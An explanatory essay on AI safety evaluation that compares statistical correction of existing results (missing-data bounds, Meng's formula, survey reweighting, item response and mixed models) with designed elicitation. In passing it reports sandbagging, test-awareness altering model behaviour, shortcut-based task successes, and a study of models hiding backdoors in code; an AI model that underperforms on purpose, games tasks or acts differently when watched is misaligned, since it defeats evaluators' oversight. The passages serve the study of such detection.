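# Statistical modelling versus designed elicitation in AI safety evaluation

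## What does a safety evaluation measure, and what are the two ways to improve it?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that helps people decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the system. Evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and study what it does. Some tests check for dangerous skills, for instance in hacking or biology, and others for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds that its model is very good at hacking may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, and one that finds bad conduct may disclose it or postpone the release.

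Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" only for tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and excludes tests of specific skills. Most writers also apply the term to capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, regardless of how likely it is to do it.

Evaluators who doubt a result can gather better evidence by writing harder tasks, running trials with human participants, or using designed elicitation. Designed elicitation is a planned effort to get a model's best performance on a task through better prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. Evaluators can instead improve their analysis of the evidence they have through post-hoc correction, which means statistically adjusting evaluation data after they are collected.

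The two approaches differ widely in cost. When Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, called for work on capability evaluations in 2025, it expected to pay between $0.2 million and $5 million per grant. On the funding site Manifund, the statisticians Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova asked for $18,500 for computing to build a statistical model of benchmark results, most of which other people had already collected. That figure somewhat understates the cost of analysis, since their salaries came from elsewhere.

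### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The procedure typically has four steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into the computers of small businesses.

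1. Specify a risk metric. The developer picks the number of businesses that one unskilled criminal with access to the model could break into in a month.
2. Construct a proxy task, which stands in for the dangerous activity that nobody can test directly. The developer sets up 100 practice computers, each with a planted weakness. Each computer is one item of the evaluation.
3. Elicit. The developer tries to get the best performance out of the model, with clear instructions, hacking tools, repeated attempts, and a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps).
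4. Extrapolate. The developer now holds a score on practice computers and needs a figure for real businesses, which have staff who notice intruders and software that nobody documented.

Spending on better evidence goes mainly into the proxy task and the elicitation, while statistical modelling is used mainly for the extrapolation. In an example from Redwood Research, researchers let a model try to hide backdoors in software, had a team of attackers write the most promising prompts, and then used statistics and game theory to estimate how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

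*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, to measure them at the level the evaluation's purpose requires. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, while elicitation tuned too closely to the test items can make it look more able.

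### Estimand, bias and standard error

If the model breaks into 20 of the 100 practice computers, its 20% score depends partly on luck, because another 100 computers of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For *n* independent items and a true success rate *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 4 percentage points here. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the developer should report 20%, give or take 8 points. With 10,000 computers, the margin would fall below 1 point. In their proposal, Aitchison and Ivanova give much the same margins for a score of 80% and complain that standard practice omits error bars altogether.

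Whether 20% is a good estimate depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluators want to know. This might be the model's success rate on such computers with plain instructions, or the rate that a determined criminal could get out of the model with the best available scaffold. If the criminal could reach 60%, the score of 20% is 40 points too low as an estimate of that rate, though it is still a sound estimate of performance with plain instructions. The 40-point gap is bias, which is error that more data of the same kind does not reduce. The typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²), so testing 10,000 computers instead of 100 reduces it only from 40.2 points to 40.0.

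Evaluators often don't state the estimand. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) describes a review of more than 400 benchmarks in which about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether the score is biased.

A small experiment shows the difference between bias and standard error in real data. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reports tests of seven small open models on eight benchmark tasks, using the original questions and 20 natural variations of each. Accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy across the variations, and the direction of the difference changed with the model and the task, so no single correction factor would fix it. Averaging over the variations also made the error bars much narrower.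 The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, the remedy was to collect new data, which took fairly few resources.

### How cheap results fall short

Results that are easy to collect can differ from the estimand in at least seven ways. The simplest problem is too few runs. Models answer with some randomness, so one attempt per item gives a noisy estimate of how often a model succeeds. Repeating each item fixes this but takes many more calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions need one million calls to a single model.

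The items may also be unrepresentative. If all 100 practice computers have weaknesses from the same textbook, the score measures performance only on that textbook's weaknesses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends diverse items for this reason. It also warns about items that are too easy. When the best models solve nearly every item, the evaluation has reached saturation and its scores no longer distinguish between them.

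Grading errors are harder to see because the score already includes them. Evaluators increasingly rely on language models to grade other models' outputs, and these graders can be wrong. A model can also earn credit through a shortcut that the task's designers never intended. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from such shortcuts. Broken tasks lower the score instead, because a model fails them despite doing nothing wrong.

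Weak elicitation corresponds to the shortfall in the burglary example. It can result from too small a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce before the evaluator stops the run. In a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range.

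A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of safety audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, with access to readings from inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings tied the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The equivalent figures for three recent Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If that is right, readers know that a bias may exist but cannot tell which way to correct for it. The 43% figure may also be too low. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently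 than researchers believe.

The last shortfall is the distance between the proxy and the harm. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares recalling the capital of Laos unaided with picking it from a list of four cities. Both tasks give evidence of someone's knowledge of geography, but the evidence is different. In her own field, biology, spotting errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help a user rescue a failed experiment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the test settings.

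Collecting more of the same data fixes only one of these seven, the shortage of runs. The two uses of the budget are competing ways to address the other six.

### The substitution argument

The case for spending on analysis runs as follows.

1. Results from existing tests are plentiful, and cheap next to new tasks, expert graders or human trials.
2. The errors and gaps in those results have structure: they follow patterns across models, items and graders.
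3. A statistical model can estimate that structure and say how uncertain the estimate is.
4. Evaluators can therefore cut back on costly data collection and lose little.

Aitchison and Ivanova argue in this direction but don't reach the full conclusion. They propose treating a capability as a latent variable, which no one observes directly but a statistical model can infer from a pattern of successes and failures. For example, solving school mathematics problems written in words requires at least understanding the text and doing accurate arithmetic. An AI model that cannot do arithmetic will tend to fail every question that requires it, in any benchmark, so correlations between questions carry information about the abilities behind them. The proposed Bayesian model would use those correlations across many benchmarks to identify capabilities, the questions that depend on each, and the AI models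 that have them. The uses they expect include finding a smaller set of benchmarks that holds most of the information, forecasting capabilities, and detecting signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model in an evaluation).

The plan depends on the first premise. Neel Nanda, who gave the project its minimum funding, objected that data are expensive to get. Aitchison answered that many people already run extensive benchmarks and that the project was trying to use their work. Nanda's worry is somewhat justified for safety evaluations in particular, because testing for dangerous capabilities often requires designing questions and running an AI agent on them, the two costs he pointed to.

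Later work gives better evidence for the third premise. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. They estimated how hard each item was and how well it distinguished between models, then chose the most informative items for each model as the test went along. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. These items only reproduce the score the full benchmark would have given with the same prompts and graders, so they inherit any bias in that score.

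*Knowing When to Stop* suggests that evaluators may routinely use more compute than statistical inference requires. It also acknowledges that they may stop before the data support a conclusion, so better analysis might sometimes lead them to use more compute.

### The design-first argument

Those who would spend on evidence first start from the decision that the evaluation serves.

1. Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it could do, including in the hands of people who try harder than the evaluators did.
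2. A test records what the model did under one particular setup.
3. Some causes of a low score leave no trace in the results. A failure for want of a good tool can look exactly like a failure for want of ability.
4. Only different data, from other setups, other tasks or human trials, can reveal those causes.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capability but not upper bounds. When a system completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much, but a failure is much less informative because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. This argument directly challenges any procedure meant to establish an upper bound.

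Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited 5% of one class of flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. When another research project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. No error bar computed from the original runs would have reached 71%. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later systems may rely less on scaffolds, but the argument would still hold if the improvement were smaller.

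Barnett and Thiergart do allow one exception, for misuse by humans. There, the evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They might manage this against amateurs, especially if they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training, but they might not against a state with large resources. The comparison fails for an AI system that acts on its own, since the system might use abilities that no human evaluator found. This also limits what designed elicitation can establish. Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough evaluation, within present methods, would raise the lower bound on a system's abilities but still not provide an upper bound.

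Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) makes the practical part of the case. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, uses "evals gap" to mean the difference between the evaluations that high-stakes decisions need and those that exist. It worries that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good evaluations are available and underestimate how long they take to build. A single good suite can take a small research team months. Apollo's example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, a significant number of which turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve. The fix was a new version whose problems skilled engineers had checked by hand. In principle, a statistical model might have flagged the suspicious problems because even strong systems failed them, but someone would still have had to read them to learn whether they were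 hard or broken.

Apollo still thinks analysis deserves attention. On the Manifund page, it recommended funding Aitchison and Ivanova's project and called latent variable models of capability clearly worth trying.

Much of the disagreement is about the third premise of the design-first argument, that some errors leave no trace. Statisticians would treat this as a question of identification, which asks whether unlimited data of the kind gathered, together with stated assumptions, would determine a single value for the estimand. The answer can differ even between versions of the same problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act overly cautious during a test of harmful requests. When a model did so on only some items, its answers formed an improbable pattern, and a statistical check caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging about 10% of ordinary models. When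 a model was equally cautious throughout, it could be mistaken for one that was naturally more cautious, and the researchers needed an earlier measurement of the same model to detect the difference.

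## When can a statistical model recover information that the data leave out?

Identification depends on how the data were generated and what the analyst is willing to assume. Larger samples and cleverer methods do not help with it, because they only improve estimation, which is about how close the analyst can get to the answer with the data at hand.

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks in a test but deliberately fails half of those scores 30%, the same as a model that does its best and can solve only 30%. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs either another kind of data, such as a second run after further training that rewards success, or an assumption, for example that the model isn't sandbagging.

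Correlations between scores can be just as ambiguous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes four test items, two for each of two abilities, with positively correlated scores. The two abilities may be related, or a single general ability may affect all four items, along with a more specific skill for each pair. With suitable parameters, both theories imply exactly the same correlations, so those correlations can't show which is right. Either theory can be used to predict scores on similar items, but the choice matters to a developer who wants to know whether improving one ability will improve the other.

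### An example with stopped runs

Missing data are the best-understood version of this problem, and they occur in AI evaluations whenever a run hits a token limit. In an invented test with 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, 45 runs finish on the short tasks, and 36 of those succeed. On the long tasks, only 15 runs finish, and 9 of those succeed. The other 40 runs, 5 short and 35 long, hit the limit. The evaluator wants to know what share of the 100 tasks the model would solve if the limit were large enough for every run to finish.

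The quickest method is to drop the stopped runs, which leaves 45 successes out of 60, or 75%. Counting every stopped run as a failure instead gives 45 out of 100, or 45%. That figure correctly measures how often the model succeeds under the current limit, but this is a different question.

The evaluator can also adjust for task length. Among finished runs, the model succeeded on 80% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. Half of all tasks are short and half are long, so the adjusted estimate is the average of the two rates, 70%. Dropping the stopped runs gave a higher figure because three quarters of the finished runs were on short tasks, where the model's success rate was higher.

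The right figure depends on why the runs stopped. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The usual classification of these processes, which *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) traces to his paper, has three types.

1. Data are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the tasks or the results, as if power cuts had ended some runs. In that case 75% is a sound estimate. The evaluator can rule this out here, because the limit stopped 10% of the short runs and 70% of the long ones.
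2. Data are missing at random when their absence depends only on things that the evaluator recorded. Here that means length: among long tasks, the stopped runs would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. The 70% estimate is then sound. The name is confusing, since the missing results may follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded facts account for it.
3. Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the missing results themselves, even among tasks of the same length. A model that gets stuck may keep writing until it hits the limit, so that the stopped runs are mostly the ones that were going badly.

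Suppose the third type applies, and that with a larger limit the model would solve 80% of the stopped short tasks but only 30% of the stopped long ones. We would then expect 4 more successes from the short tasks and 10.5 from the long ones, in addition to the 45 already known. The true rate would be 59.5%, more than 10 points below the adjusted estimate.

The results would not reveal this. If the stopped long tasks had a success rate of 60% instead of 30%, the evaluator would have the same table of finished runs, successes and stops. Any statistical test takes that table as its input, so it would give the same result in both cases. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) points out that checking a model of why data are missing requires the missing data.

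*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows, however, that one version of the missing-at-random assumption has testable consequences if at least two variables have gaps. Such tests can refute the assumption but cannot verify it. In the invented example, only one variable, success, has gaps, so an analyst cannot even refute the assumption.

Better records would make the assumption easier to believe. If the evaluator had recorded how far each run had got when it stopped, they could compare stopped runs that were making steady progress with finished runs that had looked similar at the same point. They would still have to assume that the stopped runs did not differ from the finished ones in any other way that mattered.

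The economist Charles Manski is known for an approach that avoids such assumptions. The analyst fills in the missing results with the worst possible outcomes, then with the best, and reports the range. If all 40 stopped runs would have failed, the success rate is 45%, and if all would have succeeded, it is 85%. The true rate for these 100 tasks must lie in that range. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the results are missing, and it would stay about as wide with ten thousand more tasks if the same share of runs were stopped.

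| What the evaluator assumes about the 40 stopped runs | Success rate with a larger limit |
|---|---|
| They would succeed as often as finished runs overall | 75% |
| They would succeed as often as finished runs of the same length | 70% |
| 80% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones would succeed | 59.5% |
| All of them would fail | 45% |
| Nothing | 45% to 85% |

### How much a large biased sample is worth

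Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the damage that selective recording does to an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The error is the average among recorded cases minus the true average for the whole population. Here *f* is the share of the population that was recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

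The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of recording and outcome, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as recording is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It requires no assumption about why some cases are missing, but it does require the recorded values to be correct, so it won't detect a failed task that a grader has marked as a success.

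In the invented test, *f* is 0.6 and the estimate from the finished runs is 15.5 points above the true 59.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. A random sample of about 10 tasks, all run to the end, would typically give as accurate an estimate as the 60 finished runs.

The loss can be far greater when the recorded share is small. Suppose a dataset has a million records from a population of 100 million, so that *f* is 1%, and ρ is 0.05. The middle term is √(0.99/0.01), or 9.95, and the error is 9.95 × 0.05 × σ, or about half a standard deviation. A random sample of *n* cases has a standard error of σ/√*n*, which equals half a standard deviation when *n* is 4. The million records therefore estimate the average about as accurately as four random ones would. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, the average would be off by about 25 points, while the usual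 formula would give a standard error of 0.05 points.

In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that people who would answer yes are three times as likely to be in the data as people who would answer no (about 1.5% against 0.5%). The correlation is small only because so few people of either kind were recorded. In general, a biased sample that covers a fraction *f* of the population and has correlation ρ is worth about *f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²) random cases. With the same correlation, a million records out of two million would be worth 400, so the number of records alone is a poor guide to how far to trust them.

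Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of 400. He also found that the larger a state's electorate, the further Trump's actual vote share tended to fall outside the survey's 95% interval.

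The pattern recurred eight years later in the same survey series, for the 2024 election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that the estimates for Trump were within the expected margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but off by more than ten standard errors in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas. The errors for Kamala Harris were less severe.

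### Two surveys that adjustment did not repair

Analysts can rarely calculate Meng's correlation, because doing so requires the true average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses states had given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked adults about vaccination.

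The largest survey, run by the Delphi research group with Facebook, invited active Facebook users and got about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted households by text message and email and got about 75,000 responses per round. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

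By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll had an error of about 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

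All three surveys weighted their answers to give under-represented groups more influence. The Facebook survey's weights did not account for education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But missing weights can't be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted on education and race, matched the population on both, and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence contributed, because both are related to vaccination. Neither large survey asked about party or weighted on geography below the state level.

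Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the Axios–Ipsos answers from one round in March using only age and gender, to roughly copy the Facebook method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from recruitment.

A small, carefully recruited survey can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India, one of about 25,000 people and a designed one of about 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. The designed survey was much more accurate but still overestimated it by 14 points on average.

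Researchers on the Facebook survey replied to an earlier version of the American study in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted the warning about large biased samples but argued that Meng's correlation cannot show whether a survey suits a particular purpose, such as tracking trends. They are right in principle, because subtracting one month's figure from another's removes a constant bias. But in this case the bias grew between January and May, and both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Similarly, a flawed test can still rank two AI models correctly, provided the flaw affects both equally.

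### An election survey that adjustment did repair

For 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, users of the Xbox games console could answer a daily poll about how they would vote. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used 750,148 of these interviews, from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

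To make the adjustment, the researchers first divided voters into 176,256 cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Many cells had few or no respondents, so they then fitted a model that estimated support for Barack Obama in each cell partly from similar cells. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for instance, drew on data from other women, other older people and other Ohioans. Finally, they averaged the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the electorate. The same kind of weighted average produced the 70% in the invented test, where short and long tasks were two cells of equal weight.

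On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. The estimates were accurate even for groups one would not expect to use a games console. Among women aged 65 and over, the Xbox estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the national exit poll.

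The adjustment worked only if Xbox users voted like other people in the same cell. This was plausible because the survey recorded party and past vote as well as age and sex. A Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008 would probably vote for him again whether or not he owned an Xbox. The Facebook vaccine survey had no comparable question that could account for the difference between people who answered and people who didn't.

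The sample was also large enough to include some members of the groups it mostly missed, such as older women. The researchers weighted each group by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls. Interviewers had questioned 101,638 voters outside polling stations for those polls, and the data had then been adjusted to match the official results.

So the cheap survey replaced new traditional polling but still relied on an older designed survey. The paper also appeared after the election, although its method used only information available beforehand, and one national result is a weak test of accuracy. Wang and colleagues caution that accuracy is hard to establish with so few known outcomes. They also rightly point out that polls that started with a random sample came to need adjustment too, because response rates for American telephone polls fell, by one measure, from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

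### Rubin's case for design

Statisticians who put data collection first can cite Rubin (2008), *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, which is about estimating the effect of a treatment, such as a drug or an operation. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody measured. Without randomisation, the researcher has to find out who chose each person's treatment and what they knew, and then compare people who were alike in those respects.

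If the data lack those facts, Rubin usually advises looking for other data. He writes that "no amount of fancy analysis can salvage an inadequate data base" unless substantial scientific knowledge supports the heroic assumptions needed. He gives the same advice when the treated and untreated groups hardly overlap.

Rubin defines design as all collecting, organising and analysing of data that happens before anyone looks at the outcomes, including work on data that other people gathered. In one of his examples, US government auditors wanted to know whether breast-conserving surgery worked as well as mastectomy in ordinary practice. Six randomised trials had found nearly equal survival, but the surgeons and aftercare in those trials may have been unusually good. A new trial would have taken about a decade.

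The auditors instead used about five thousand cases from an existing cancer database. They asked physicians what influenced the choice of operation, listed about twenty factors, and found that the database contained all of them. They sorted the women into five groups by their estimated probability of having one operation rather than the other, and compared survival within each group. The results broadly agreed with the trials.

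His argument therefore supports analysing existing data when those data contain the factors that matter, and doesn't show that evaluators must always collect new data. In the breast cancer study, it took careful enquiry to establish that the data contained those factors. An AI evaluator who adjusts for task length merely because the log includes it has skipped that enquiry.

Rubin also insists that researchers hide the outcomes until the design is complete. Evaluators could easily adopt this rule by deciding how to treat stopped runs before seeing which runs succeeded. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows that three treatments of the stopped runs give 75%, 70% and 45% can choose the one that suits them.

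### What analysis can do without identification

An evaluator can sometimes make a decision without knowing the exact answer. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the model can solve more than 40% of the tasks in the invented test. The lower bound is 45%, so the developer should add them regardless of why the runs stopped. If the threshold were 90%, the developer would not need to add them, because the upper bound is 85%.

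For thresholds in between, the evaluator can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the estimate under a range of assumptions to show how much it changes. If we still assume that 80% of the stopped short tasks would succeed, the overall rate is 49% + 0.35*r*, where *r* is the unknown success rate on the stopped long tasks. The overall rate is 49% if *r* is zero, 59.5% if *r* is 30%, and 84% if *r* is 100%.

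With a threshold of 50%, two successes among the 35 stopped long runs would be enough to cross it. Few people would doubt that at least two would succeed, particularly as scores in some real tests have kept rising with the token budget. With a threshold of 65%, *r* would have to exceed about 46%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, so the decision depends on a number that the test did not measure.

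Bradley and colleagues did something similar with their vaccine results. In case the CDC's figures were wrong, they repeated the calculation assuming errors of 5% and 10% in either direction. With a 5% error, the Facebook survey's overestimate was between 14 and 20 points instead of 17, which did not change the conclusion.

A weak assumption can also narrow the bounds. If stopped runs would succeed no more often than finished runs of the same length, the upper bound in the invented test falls from 85% to 70%. The assumption seems reasonable if models hit the limit mainly when they are stuck. But some models may give up quickly on hopeless tasks and use most of their tokens on difficult ones they eventually solve. For such a model, the assumption would be wrong and the 70% upper bound would be too low. A sensitivity analysis has the same weakness, since it covers only the possibilities the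 analyst thought to include.

When the answer remains too uncertain, the analysis still shows which new data to collect. In the invented test, the evaluator could rerun the 5 stopped short tasks and a random 10 of the 35 stopped long ones with the larger limit. If 3 of the 10 succeed, the estimate of *r* is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 points. Because the stopped long tasks are 35% of the test, this uncertainty adds about 5 points to the standard error of the overall rate. Fifteen reruns would replace a range of 45% to 85% with an estimate near 60%, plus or minus 10 points, without any assumption about why runs hit the limit. Evaluators can use careful human labels in the same way to check automatic graders.

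### Four questions to ask about a correction

A reader who meets a statistically corrected evaluation result can ask four questions about it.

1. Did the evaluators record the cause of the error? The Xbox survey had party and past vote, which probably accounted for most of the difference between console owners and other voters. In the invented test, the evaluator recorded the length of each task but not whether the model was stuck.

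2. Is there overlap between the cases with results and the cases without? A model can estimate how older women vote from a few older women, but from none at all it has to extrapolate from other people. If all 50 long runs had hit the limit, the 60% success rate for finished long tasks would not exist, and any figure for them would be a guess based on short tasks. The bounds would widen to between 36% and 91%.

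3. Is there an outside anchor, meaning a measurement that doesn't share the error? The CDC's counts revealed a bias in the vaccine surveys that their own margins of error gave no hint of. An anchor can help even when nobody knows the cause of the error, because it measures the error directly. It does so only for the quantity it covers. From June 2021, another American survey, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weighted its answers to match the CDC's vaccination figures. This removed the error in vaccination by construction but did not guarantee that its other answers were right.

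4. Does the assumption carry over to a new model? Xbox weights from 2008 still worked in 2012. The vaccine surveys were less stable. Their errors were only a few points in January 2021, so a correction fitted then would have been much too small by May. An AI evaluator may find that an older model solved half as many stopped tasks as finished ones and apply that ratio to its successor. If the successor makes better use of long runs, the ratio will understate what it can do, and the evaluator will need a few new reruns to find out.

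## What can hierarchical models and item response theory add to cheap benchmark scores?

Statisticians have more data from benchmarks than from most safety tests, because dozens or even thousands of AI models have answered the same questions. Hierarchical models use these results to estimate related quantities together, such as an AI model's success rates on several topics. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses them to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

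### Two meanings of accuracy

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on similar ones. The best estimate may be 70% for both, but the uncertainty is different.

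The difference comes from two kinds of variation. Between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to another. Within-item variance measures how much its results change when it attempts the same item again. If the evaluator runs *n* items *k* times each, the average score has

variance = between-item variance/*n* + within-item variance/(*nk*)

and the standard error is the square root of this. For generalized accuracy, both terms count. For benchmark accuracy, only the second does, because the items are fixed. The table uses invented variances of 0.15 between items and 0.06 within them.

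| Test | Total runs | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 4.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 items, ten times each | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 400 items, once each | 400 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

Repeating the 100 items takes 900 more runs and barely improves the estimate of generalized accuracy. Even with unlimited repetitions, the standard error would not fall below about 3.9 points. Adding 300 new items halves the original standard error, though new items may be expensive if experts have to write them. An evaluator who mistook the 1,000 repeated runs for 1,000 different items would report a standard error of only 1.4 points.

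### Models of ability and difficulty

A generalized linear mixed model describes the individual results instead of just averaging them. A simple version for benchmark data is

log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − *b*ⱼ, where *b*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, *s*²)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model *i* succeeds on item *j* in one run, θᵢ is the AI model's ability, and *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the probability is 50% and can take any positive or negative value. The second part of the formula treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities) with random ones (the difficulties).

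Generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole bell curve of difficulties, while benchmark accuracy is the average over only the items in the test.

The two-parameter item response model adds one number per item:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

The new parameter, *a*ⱼ, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a*ⱼ is 1 for every item, the formula gives the same curve as the mixed model above, known as the Rasch model. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty then succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27%. If *a*ⱼ is 2, the rates are 88% and 12%.

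### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to simulated data and to results from 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's own summary, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond.

1. The simple average divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three. For benchmark accuracy, they were much wider than necessary.
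2. The "regression-free" method also uses averages, but it takes account of repeated runs on each item. It gave narrower intervals for both kinds of accuracy.
3. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, with similar estimates of the accuracy itself.

Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a clear lead on the published questions may not hold for new ones.

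The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, the item difficulties must follow a bell curve, and the items must have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and limits its claim about their efficiency to well-specified models.

Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled items as undergraduate, graduate or expert level, but the typical estimated difficulty was almost the same for all three labels. Either different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or the labels are unreliable even for people. Evaluators who use human judgements of difficulty to build a test of dangerous skills could run into the same problem.

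The statistical models also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, their results varied more from question to question but less between attempts at the same question. By the variance formula, an evaluator should therefore use extra runs on new questions for the table task, while repeating questions would help relatively more on the logic task.

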